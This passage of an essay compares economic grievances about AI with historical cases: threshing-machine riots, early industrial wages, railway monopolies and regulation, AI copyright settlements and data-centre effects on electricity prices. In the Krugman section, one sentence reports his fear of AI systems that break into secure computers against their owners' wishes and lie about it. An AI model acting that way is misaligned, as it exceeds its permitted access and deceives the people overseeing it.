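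Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a reason to own a machine that had nothing to do with the mood of the labourers, and found it in the soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and the heavy clay soils of Britain were hard to grow wheat on. Parishes with more clay therefore had fewer machines. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, an otherwise similar parish with nothing but heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If the soil affected riots only through the machines, dividing one number by the other gives the effect of a machine:

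0.218 fewer riots / 0.034 fewer machines = about 6.4 riots per machine

The full estimates are 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots for each machine, while a simple regression that ignores the soil gives only 0.35 to 0.39. The larger estimates are hard to take literally, because the average parish had 0.3 riots. Missing records probably explain much of their size. If newspapers and surveys recorded only about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and each real one caused about 0.7 riots. Even after this rough correction, the machines would still be an important cause.

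The method also depends on soil having no other connection with riots. Clay parishes resembled other parishes in population density, poor relief and mix of occupations, and had no less unrest before 1830, which supports the assumption. It could still fail if, for example, the poor harvest of 1830 hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others.

How labourers reacted to the same machine depended on what other ways they had to make a living. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half, because labourers who could find work in a mill had less reason to riot. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, turning it into private property. Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and without that land they depended entirely on wages. Caprettini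 and Voth call these results "suggestive", because the soil method does not work well with only half the parishes and they had to use simple regressions.

The machines were a cause of the riots, and the circumstances around them determined how strongly people reacted. Enclosure was an institutional change because it changed who owned the land. A nearby mill town was not a rule or a policy, but it partly compensated displaced men by offering them other paid work. Even near the towns, though, parishes with machines had clearly more riots than those without.

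The presence of threshing machines explains where people rioted better than it explains when they rioted. As Griffin points out, a farm in West Sussex had installed a threshing mill nearly forty years before rioters attacked the county's machines. By 1830, labourers had become poorer and far more of them were out of work. They also demanded higher wages, better poor relief and lower tithes (payments to the Church). In parts of Hampshire with few threshing machines, they attacked workhouses instead.

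Small farmers lost out as well as labourers, because they could not afford the machines and had to compete with large farmers who could. During riots in East Anglia in 1822, a farmer named Goose bribed men to break a machine. In 1830, some farmers in Wiltshire left their own machines in the open for the crowd to destroy.

The government executed 19 people for their part in the Swing riots and transported 505 to a penal colony in what is now Tasmania. Yet the rioters made some gains, as threshing machines did not come back into general use in many districts until the early 1840s. After the riots, some landowners also began to let small plots of land to labourers. This made up for a little of what they had lost through enclosure, but it depended on the landowner's goodwill.

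### Wages in early industrial Britain

Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that most workers did not do well in the period when a few thousand threshers and croppers were ruined. Between 1780 and 1840, he writes, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

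In Allen's explanation, the new inventions increased the demand for capital, so owners of capital earned more. They invested much of their profit in more machines and buildings. By about the middle of the nineteenth century, there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Workers as a group eventually gained, but a cropper who lost his trade in 1812 would have been old or dead by the time wages rose.

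Economic historians disagree about nearly all the numbers for the earlier period. Crafts recalculated the growth of output per worker from Allen's sources and got 39% instead of 46%. Of the main real wage estimates he lists, Charles Feinstein's is the lowest, while Gregory Clark's and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's are higher.

| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker (Allen) | 46% |
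| Output per worker (Crafts's correction) | 39% |
| Real wages (Feinstein) | 12% |
| Real wages (Feinstein's pay data, Allen's cost of living) | 18% |
| Real wages (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real wages (Clark) | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the optimistic series.

Crafts's more important correction concerns profits. To find out how much of a firm's income goes to its workers, we have to compare wages with the price of what the firm sells, not what workers buy. Suppose a spinner's pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of yarn falls by a fifth. She can buy no more bread than before, but her employer has to sell 25% more yarn to pay her. Something like this happened in Britain as the prices of cotton and other manufactured goods fell. Crafts estimates that labour's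 share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits' share also rose, while landowners' share fell.

In December 2025, the US think tank ITIF used this kind of research to attack the lesson that many writers had drawn for AI. Its paper *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* rejects the idea that factory owners kept the gains for half a century before workers benefited. It blames slow wage growth on debts from the Napoleonic Wars, repeated bad harvests, and productivity growth of under 0.4% a year until 1830, which it says left little new output for anyone to capture.

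ITIF is right that the history is contested. Crafts, too, tells economists who want an example of technology sharply reducing labour's share to "look elsewhere". But on his figures, output per worker still rose 1.6 times as much as workers' real earnings between 1770 and 1840. These figures are all averages. The average wage can rise in a year when threshers lose half their winter income, so even Clark's optimistic estimates would not show that the Luddites or the Swing rioters were wrong about their own losses. Slow productivity growth also makes the period a poor guide to AI for both optimists and pessimists. If AI raises output much faster than steam and cotton did, there will be more to share, but we can't predict from the British figures who will get it.

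### AI and young workers

The evidence on AI and jobs is still mixed, and the clearest signs of harm concern people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the firms studied rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

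Workers aged 22 to 25 had a different experience. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If the first group had kept pace with the second, its employment would have reached 110% of the starting level instead of 89%:

89 / 110 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

The shortfall has grown since July 2025, when it was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. As the theory of tasks predicts, the declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, such as answering routine customer questions, rather than in those where it helps them do the work themselves.

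Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll records. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

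France shows a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people are also leaving or losing permanent jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not clearly differ from that at other firms.

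In both countries, employers seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing staff. This makes the losers hard to identify. A thresher in 1830 could see the machine that had taken his winter's work, but a graduate who gets no reply to fifty applications cannot tell whether AI, a weak economy or a better candidate was responsible. Severance pay would not help her either, because it goes to people who lose a job they already have.

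Workers may also make the opposite mistake and resent AI for job losses it did not cause. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

### Krugman on a boom that creates few jobs

A technology can also be unpopular because most people gain nothing from it, even if they lose nothing. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) makes this argument about the United States, describing AI as a technology that enriches a few people and hardly benefits anyone else. He writes that companies have never spent so much to create so few jobs.

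A data centre needs few staff once it is running. Employment in the official category that covers data centres and some other activities has fallen since November 2022. Building one creates fewer jobs than one might expect from its price, because about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI site goes on computers and related equipment, and most of the computing hardware is imported. Krugman blames the boom for much of a recent rise in interest rates. If he is right, people who never use AI may be paying more for their mortgages because of it.

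But jobs are an incomplete measure of who gains. In the threshing example, people who bought grain gained £20 without being hired. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter also gains, and employment figures don't record it. Krugman doesn't estimate these benefits, so his case is stronger as an account of where the money goes than as a measure of everything people get from AI.

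Krugman also does not test whether people dislike AI because of the lack of benefits. Annenberg's finding that frequent users are less negative than non-users fits his view, but people who already disliked AI may have avoided it. He does not claim that distribution is the only reason for concern. He thinks people should be "very afraid" of AI systems that break into secure computers against their owners' intentions and lie about it, and he would presumably still think so if everyone owned a share in the companies.

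### Measured losses and expected losses

Far more people fear job losses from AI than have had a measurable loss themselves. If complaints about jobs followed measured losses, they would come mainly from young people in occupations exposed to AI and from those close to them. There is some sign of this, since young Americans are more negative about AI than older ones and have recently become more so. But most American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In France, 62% of people think it puts jobs at risk, according to a 2025 survey cited by DG Trésor. DG Trésor also concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

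Some people who expect fewer jobs are worried about others rather than themselves. A retired teacher with a secure pension may expect fewer jobs because her grandson cannot find one, so her answer would reflect a loss that has already happened to him.

Employers' expectations give the fear some support. Genre and Parpais report that, in an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, respondents expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But Banque de France (2026) found in May that euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Both could be true if the firms that adopt AI first take business from the rest. Growing firms may also simply be more willing to invest in AI.

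Fear of losing a job to AI in the future is still a complaint about institutions if a secure income after the loss would remove the fear. Comparing workers who face similar risks from AI but have different protection against unemployment could test whether it would.

People also complained about expected losses in the age of machine-breaking. In 1791, a farmer named Patterson installed a threshing machine at Wimbledon and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops as well. Griffin reports that local labourers threatened revenge because they foresaw the consequences. They had lost little work so far, but one machine serving every farm in the parish could have taken most of their work.

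Hobsbawm explains why early complaints may matter more than late ones. Employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and jobs were plentiful, so few people resisted. By the time trade turned bad, new workers were running the machines, and the original workers could no longer stop production by refusing to work. Workers who object to AI before job losses appear in employment statistics may be exaggerating the danger, but their employers still need them, so they have a chance to negotiate over how the gains are shared.

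## Who owns the technology

The threshers in the earlier example complained because they had lost money. But people who gain from a technology, like the doctors whose AI assistants all came from one company, may still resent depending on its owner. American farmers made this complaint about railways in the 1870s, and critics of AI now make it about a few technology companies.

### The Grangers and the railways

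Much of the farmers' campaign came from the National Grange, a fraternal society. In its declaration of purposes from February 1874, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Farmers' Movement*, the Grange wrote "We are not enemies of railroads", and said the same of canals and of any corporation that served farmers' interests. It called on every state to provide more ways of carrying crops cheaply to the coast, but it also declared that "we oppose the tyranny of monopolies".

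A society that wants new laws has good reason to sound moderate, so the declaration proves little by itself. But the farmers' practical demands were consistent with it, because they wanted more transport on better terms. At a convention in Topeka in March 1873, Kansas farmers asked their legislature to regulate freight charges and fares "upon a basis of justice". They also asked Congress to build transport routes, at public expense if necessary.

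Charles Robinson, the first governor of Kansas, told the convention that the state had parallel railway lines, but "they combine and do not compete". He wanted farmers to form a combination of their own, with a national board to set the price of their crops, and did not propose to break up the existing ones. He seems to have objected more to farmers' weak position against a monopoly than to monopoly itself.

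### Why a shorter journey could cost more

Farmers especially resented paying more for a short journey than other customers paid for a longer one on the same line. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886) describes one such case. The railway charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but $65 to carry the same weight from Gilman, which is 86 miles closer to New York.

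Several railways competed for traffic between large cities, while many small towns had only one line. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) explain in their commentary on the case that competition could push long-haul prices below the cost of running the line. The railways then made up the difference by charging short-haul customers more.

Combining the real prices with invented costs shows how this works. Suppose the railway has rivals in Peoria but none in Gilman, and each town sends 1,000 carloads a year. Each carload costs the railway an extra $35 to carry from Peoria and $33 from Gilman. The railway also pays $30,000 a year for track, stations and interest, however much it carries.

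| Price from Peoria | Price from Gilman | Left after running costs | Profit after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | $65 | $36,000 | $6,000 |
| $39 | $39 | $10,000 | −$20,000 |
| $65 (rivals take all the traffic) | $65 | $32,000 | $2,000 |
| $52 (rivals raise their prices too) | $52 | $36,000 | $6,000 |

At the original prices, Gilman contributed $32,000 towards the fixed costs and Peoria only $4,000. If the railway had charged everyone the Peoria price, it would have gone bankrupt and Gilman might have lost its trains. But the farmers' complaint was reasonable, since the railway charged Gilman more because it could, and it could have earned the same profit by charging both towns $52.

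Suppose a Gilman farmer earns $80 more for a carload in New York than he would at home. If the railway charges $65 to carry it, he gains $15, so he keeps using it. But he knows that the railway could charge $75 next year and he would still have to pay. A lower price would settle his complaint about money, but he would still depend on the railway's goodwill unless a competing line or a law protected him.

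### What the law achieved

Nine firms that ran grain warehouses in Chicago had been fixing the price of storage together, so Illinois set a maximum. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that an owner who puts property to a use that affects the whole community must accept public control of that use, and he applied the same principle to railways in other cases. Justice Stephen Field dissented, objecting that the public has an even greater interest in housing, so by this reasoning a legislature could fix every rent in the state.

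The *Wabash* decision in October 1886 greatly weakened this remedy. The Court ruled that a state could not regulate charges for any part of a journey that crossed its borders, such as a shipment of grain to New York. Less than four months later, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act. The Act required "reasonable and just" charges, made railways publish their prices, and banned secret discounts for favoured customers. It also prohibited railways from charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one on the same line, in the same direction and "under substantially similar circumstances". The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules.

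The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* concludes that the law was "not very effective" in practice. The legal historian James Ely explains why in Kearney, Speta and colleagues' symposium *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*. The commission could reject an unreasonable price but could not set a new one. If a railway ignored its orders, the commission had to go to court, where judges could hear new evidence and decide the facts again.

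The Supreme Court confirmed both limits in 1897. According to Gordon's *Long Haul-Short Haul Rate Discrimination*, in one of that year's cases the Court also effectively nullified the short-haul rule by finding that the circumstances of the two journeys were different enough that the rule did not apply. Congress gave the commission power to set prices in 1906 and removed the phrase about similar circumstances in 1910, 37 years after the Topeka convention.

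Some farmers did benefit sooner. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) reports that short-haul prices fell after the Act and long-haul prices rose, as in the last row of the table. In the paper's model, the short-haul rule makes price wars more expensive. A railway that cuts its Peoria price to win customers must also cut its Gilman price, so it has less reason to start a price war.

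The Act may therefore have helped the railways too. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that railway shares rose because of the Act and fell when the courts weakened the commission in the 1890s. Investors apparently expected regulation to protect railways from one another. The role of the short-haul rule is less clear. In the later version of their paper, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1990) found that railway shares lost some of their gains after the commission's first interpretations of the rule, and the pattern of losses did not fit their theory.

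### Who controls the parts of the AI industry

AI companies, like railways, spend heavily before they serve their first customer. Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop a model and $50 a year to serve each subscriber. A company with 100 million subscribers can recover its costs in a year by charging each of them $60. A company with 10 million would have to charge $150. A newcomer therefore needs investors who can bear large losses until it grows, and few companies can find them.

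Chips are one of the largest of these costs, and most big buyers get them mainly from Nvidia. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, 93% of it from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so its products cost it about 25 cents per dollar of sales. After all other expenses and taxes, it kept 56 cents of each dollar as profit, or $65.3 billion for the quarter.

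These are some of the clearest figures so far on who holds the gains from AI. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in that quarter through dividends and share buybacks. Many people own a little of Nvidia through a pension fund, but people without savings get none of this money. Nvidia's high margin suggests that customers have few good alternatives, but it does not prove that the company has abused its position, because a high margin can also be a reward for making a better product.

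A few companies also own most of the computers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that runs on chips Google designed itself. A very large company can therefore avoid much of its dependence on Nvidia. The others have some bargaining power with Nvidia, because its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

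OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the leading models but depend on these large companies for almost all their computing, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Because they rely on a few suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position than their fame suggests.

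The owners of popular software also control how AI reaches people. Google and Microsoft can add AI to the email and office programs that businesses already use. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another in a minute, much as a Peoria merchant could choose another railway. A firm with ten years of documents in one company's system is more like the Gilman farmer, because moving would be expensive.

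### AI Now's argument about unaccountable power

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, makes the fullest case that ownership is the main problem. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. On this view, people who are satisfied with ChatGPT have as much reason to object to the company's power as anyone else.

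From about 2012, researchers found that they could make models much better by using more data and computing power. Large technology companies already had both, along with the money to hire specialists and products through which they could sell the results. Building ever larger models therefore suited these companies, and because they employed many of the leading researchers, they could steer the field further in that direction.

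According to AI Now, start-ups did not change this much, because they needed the same resources. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Cloud companies rent out the computers, so they can profit from the boom even if the start-ups fail. Robinson's complaint about railways that combined instead of competing applies here in a milder form. Amazon and Google have not merged with Anthropic, but both own stakes in it, and Google also competes with it.

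AI Now also discusses people who never chose to use AI. Employers, banks and government agencies use it to make decisions about job applicants, borrowers and immigrants, who often cannot refuse it or correct its mistakes. The railway had to persuade the farmer to ship his corn, but a software company doesn't have to persuade the borrower, because its customer is the bank. Even vigorous competition among software companies might therefore only give the bank a cheaper way to reject borrowers.

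AI Now wrote that AI companies had no profitable uses for their products and none "on the horizon", but the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown rapidly. This growth weakens AI Now's claim that the industry is a bubble, though it may strengthen the claim about power, because a profitable company depends less on its investors and on government help.

AI Now's remedy also goes further than the Grange's. The farmers wanted more railways under better rules, whereas AI Now wants society to reject the "current industry trajectory around large scale AI". It holds that very large models and powerful companies developed together, so rules about prices and access would leave the cause in place. If that is right, changing who owns AI without changing the technology is harder than it was with railways.

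Other writers use "ownership" for a complaint that is mainly about how AI's owners make their money. In Scientific American's *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, the media scholar Joseph Jones writes that we should worry about who owns AI instead of fearing the technology. His examples include apps that share intimate data and a social network that kept people on its site by showing them posts that made them angry. Smaller companies that depend on advertising would have the same reasons to do these things, so breaking up the largest companies might not help.

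### How much experts worry about it

Experts mention the power of companies far more than the public does. In Pew's open question, 2% of worried Americans named technology companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, who answered anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and could then revise their answers. Each chose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5% of the experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

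If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the experts chose power centralisation about twice as often as chance would predict. Still, more than three quarters of them left it out of their top three. It led the next risk, disinformation (22.1%), by about four people. The category's full name was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so some who chose it may have been thinking more about inequality than control.

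Experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. For power centralisation, the average estimate was 18% if governments and companies took no new measures and 11% if they took practical, affordable ones. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse. These percentages summarise opinions, and they are hard to interpret because a financial loss and the end of democracy count as equally catastrophic.

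A smaller European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It asked policymakers, researchers and others about risks to democratic societies in 2024. Concentration of power came first, at 55%, but only 22 people took part in that round, and only two worked in industry.

### Competition, falling costs and open models

Critics of the ownership complaint can reply that AI looks more like Peoria than Gilman, because several companies offer models of similar quality and customers can often switch easily. Prices have also fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the cheapest models that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The price of a million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) fell nearly 300-fold, from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

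This is a strong reply to the fear of high prices but a weaker one to the fear of dependence, because a company can sell a cheap service and still decide which topics its model will cover, whom to serve and when to withdraw a version that customers rely on. Low prices may not last either. Railways competed for long-haul traffic at prices below cost, and then looked for customers who had no alternative.

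Open-weight models address dependence more directly. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its rules. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming.

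Open models do less to reduce dependence on chips and data centres. After DeepSeek's release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in one day because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. But Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was twice that of a year earlier. When AI became cheaper, people used more of it, and much of that use still ran on the same companies' hardware. However, a user with an open model can choose among several cloud companies, which is more choice than the Gilman farmer had.

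### Creators and unpaid training data

Writers and artists complain that AI companies have copied their work to train models without asking or paying. They want the law to protect their property, whereas the Grangers wanted it to limit what railway owners could do with theirs. A copyright holder can stop someone from printing copies of a book but cannot stop a reader from learning from it, and creators and AI companies disagree about which of these training more closely resembles.

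In June 2025, US federal judge William Alsup issued a split ruling in a case that three authors had brought against Anthropic. He found that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, and that Anthropic could lawfully scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

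Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Authors generally had to share the money with their publishers, and lawyers' fees came out of it. The settlement covered only what Anthropic had already done. It gave the company no licence for future training and did not establish a right to payment for training. An author whose novel Anthropic had bought second-hand and scanned got nothing, even if the model had learned just as much from it.

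Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in favour of Meta, but mainly because the authors had presented weak evidence. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

Rules on permission and payment would remove the complaint about unpaid copying, as they would for the publisher in the first section, but the payments might be smaller than creators hope. If a company with $10 billion in revenue divided a tenth of it equally among ten million creators, each would receive $100.

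Even a model trained only on books by willing, well-paid novelists could compete with them by producing thrillers that sold for less than theirs. A royalty on the model's sales might replace the income they lost, but it would do little for a young writer who had no earlier books to license and could not find a publisher. It also would not satisfy people who share Chiang's view that art depends on the context in which someone made it.

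Paying creators could also make the ownership problem worse. Unlike a large company, a university or small start-up cannot afford a $1.5 billion settlement. If every developer had to license millions of works before training a model, the fixed cost of entering the industry would rise, and the dominant companies would face fewer rivals. Lower fees for small or non-commercial developers would reduce this effect, but creators would receive less from them.

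## Who bears the side effects

The neighbours of a data centre complain about an externality, a harm that somebody else's decision has imposed on them. Some of them have never used a chatbot. An author whose novel helped to train a model could at least receive a licence fee for supplying something the company wanted, but the neighbours supply nothing to license. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 data centres were operating in the United States in February 2026, with at least 1,500 more in development.

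People who live beside a data centre can hear its fans. The most widespread side effect, higher electricity bills, is harder to notice because a data centre can raise the bill of a family a hundred miles away whose own use has not changed.

### How one large user can raise everyone's price

A grid needs enough power plants for the hottest afternoon of the year, and some of them sit idle on most other days. Some grid operators therefore pay plants for being available, on top of what the plants earn by selling electricity. PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest US electricity market, covering 13 states and Washington, D.C., sets this payment by auction, normally three years in advance. In simplified form, each plant's owner names a price for its capacity, measured in megawatts (MW). PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when it has enough capacity to meet forecast demand. It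 then pays every accepted plant the price of the highest offer it accepted.

Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW, and the owner of the most expensive plant it needs charges $50 per MW per day. Data centres then add 5,000 MW of demand. Nobody can build a new plant in time, so the operator turns to old plants whose owners want $250, and now every plant's owner gets $250.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
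| Price per MW-day | $50 | $250 |
| Existing customers pay per year | $1.8 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Data centres pay per year | nothing | $0.46 billion |

The existing customers still need 100,000 MW, and mostly the same plants provide it, but they pay far more:

100,000 MW × $200 × 365 days = $7.3 billion a year

A household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak times would pay $219 of this, or about $18 a month.

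The data centres in the example pay the full cost of the extra plants. The $7.3 billion goes from households and businesses to the owners of existing plants. This transfer is a pecuniary externality, and it may be temporary, because a price of $250 gives companies a good reason to build new plants that can make a profit at $100.

New power lines can raise bills in a different way. Imagine a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so each kWh has to bring in 10 cents. A data centre arrives and buys another 2 billion kWh, but it needs lines and substations that cost $300 million a year. If regulators spread that cost over everyone, the price becomes:

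$1.3 billion / 12 billion kWh = 10.8 cents

The existing customers now pay $83 million a year more for equipment they did not need. Regulators could instead charge the data centre the whole $300 million, and everyone else would still pay 10 cents. If the new equipment cost only $100 million, sharing the cost would lower everyone's price to 9.2 cents, because the data centre would also help pay for the old lines. A data centre can therefore raise or lower its neighbours' bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for any new equipment.

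### What customers of PJM have paid

Real prices on the PJM grid have risen even more steeply than in the example. New Jersey's utility regulator investigated them, and *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that capacity cost $28.92 per MW-day in the auction for 2024/25 and $269.92 in the next one. The price has been between $325 and $334 in each auction since, and would have been higher without a temporary cap. In the latest auction, in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW at the cap of $325, for a total of $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). Some customers don't pay this price because their utility owns its power plants or buys from plants under a separate contract.

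Monitoring Analytics, an independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuses and errors, estimates the effect of data centres by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been without their demand. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, or 38%, to data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46%.

Capacity is only one part of the cost of electricity. In the first seven months of 2026, wholesale power on the PJM grid cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $106.05 if data centres had not raised the price of capacity. The difference, $10.48, is 9% of the total. If its supplier passed on the full amount, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $10 more each month. About two-thirds of the rise in wholesale costs since the same months of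 2025 came from the price of energy, not capacity, and a severe winter storm in January contributed to it. But the 9% may understate data centres' full effect. Joseph Bowring, head of Monitoring Analytics, told the trade publication Utility Dive that they have also made energy and transmission more expensive.

PJM's customers are paying partly for capacity to supply data centres that do not exist yet. In the auction before the latest one, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, about $6.2 billion of it to future ones, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel some of them, customers may have paid for power plants that nobody needs. Local protests make this more likely. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS has noted growing opposition and the cancellation of some major projects. Residents who stop a data centre in their town can therefore avoid its noise but still have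 to pay for the capacity meant to supply it.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) instead blame the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they rebuild the model and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The introduction to a study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission cites a combination of new demand (mainly from data centres), the closure of old plants and slow construction of new ones.

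These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. In the invented example, the price would have stayed at $50 either if the data centres had not come or if somebody had built 5,000 MW of cheap plants in time. The arrival of the data centres and the lack of new plants each account for the whole $7.3 billion, so estimates for different causes can add up to more than the total. The monitor's figure shows what customers would have paid without data centres, but not whether data centres or slow permits deserve the blame.

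High prices have also failed to attract as many new power plants as economists would expect. Lahvis and colleagues report that PJM's two latest auctions fell 5.6% short of the intended safety margin, after several years of record prices. Permits, site selection and equipment shortages delay new plants. Investors also hesitate because each auction guarantees a price for only one year and nobody knows how many data centres will be built. This weakens Holcombe and Sobel's defence of pecuniary externalities for the PJM grid, at least for now, because customers are paying a price meant to attract new plants and getting few of them. The shortfall is also a real externality, because a thinner margin raises everyone's risk of a blackout and benefits nobody.

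### Studies that found lower bills

Outside PJM, and before 2025, much of the evidence suggests that data centres did not raise electricity prices. EPRI, a research institute that electric companies largely fund, studied US prices from 2015 to 2024. Earlier work had found that states where electricity sales grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises. But data centres may choose places with cheap power, which would hide any increase they cause. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) adjusts for this choice and still finds that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household prices by roughly 4%.

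CloudHQ, a data-centre developer, paid the consultancy E3 to study Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. E3 (2026) modelled 2,187 versions of the utility Dominion's system without the past growth in data centres. Dominion's households paid 13.4 cents per kWh in 2023, less than in 98% of those versions. A household using 1,000 kWh a month saved about $2. CloudHQ had an obvious interest in this result, but EPRI's separate result points in the same direction. As in the power-line example, a new user helps to pay for equipment that already exists.

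The savings are small, and the evidence is mixed. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average price increase in some US counties after their first data centre opened. It also notes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the usual link between growing demand and smaller price increases everywhere except in the PJM region.

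The dates explain much of the disagreement. The studies that found savings cover periods ending in 2023 or 2024, and the first of PJM's expensive auctions set prices from June 2025. A new customer helps spread the cost of a grid's power plants and lines while there is spare capacity, but raises the price for everyone once capacity runs short. Virginia is on the PJM grid, so the same households could have saved $2 a month in 2023 and lost several times as much in 2026.

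### Noise, fumes and water

Data centres expose their neighbours to noise and fumes. Cooling fans run day and night. Most data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and some burn gas on site because the grid cannot supply them soon enough. Quieter fans, cleaner generators or a greater distance from houses can remove most of the harm. These measures cost money, but the law can require them.

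A data centre's water use can strain a small town more than a large city. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and each gallon carries away about 2.6 kWh of heat. A data centre that uses 100 MW all day produces 2.4 million kWh of heat. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 930,000 gallons a day, as much as some 3,000 American homes use. People in a large city might not notice the extra demand, but a town with 3,000 homes would have to double its supply.

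Companies can avoid most of this water use by cooling their data centres with air or with water in a closed loop, but those systems generally use more electricity. A company that switches because its neighbours object to its water use may therefore slightly raise electricity bills for people much farther away.

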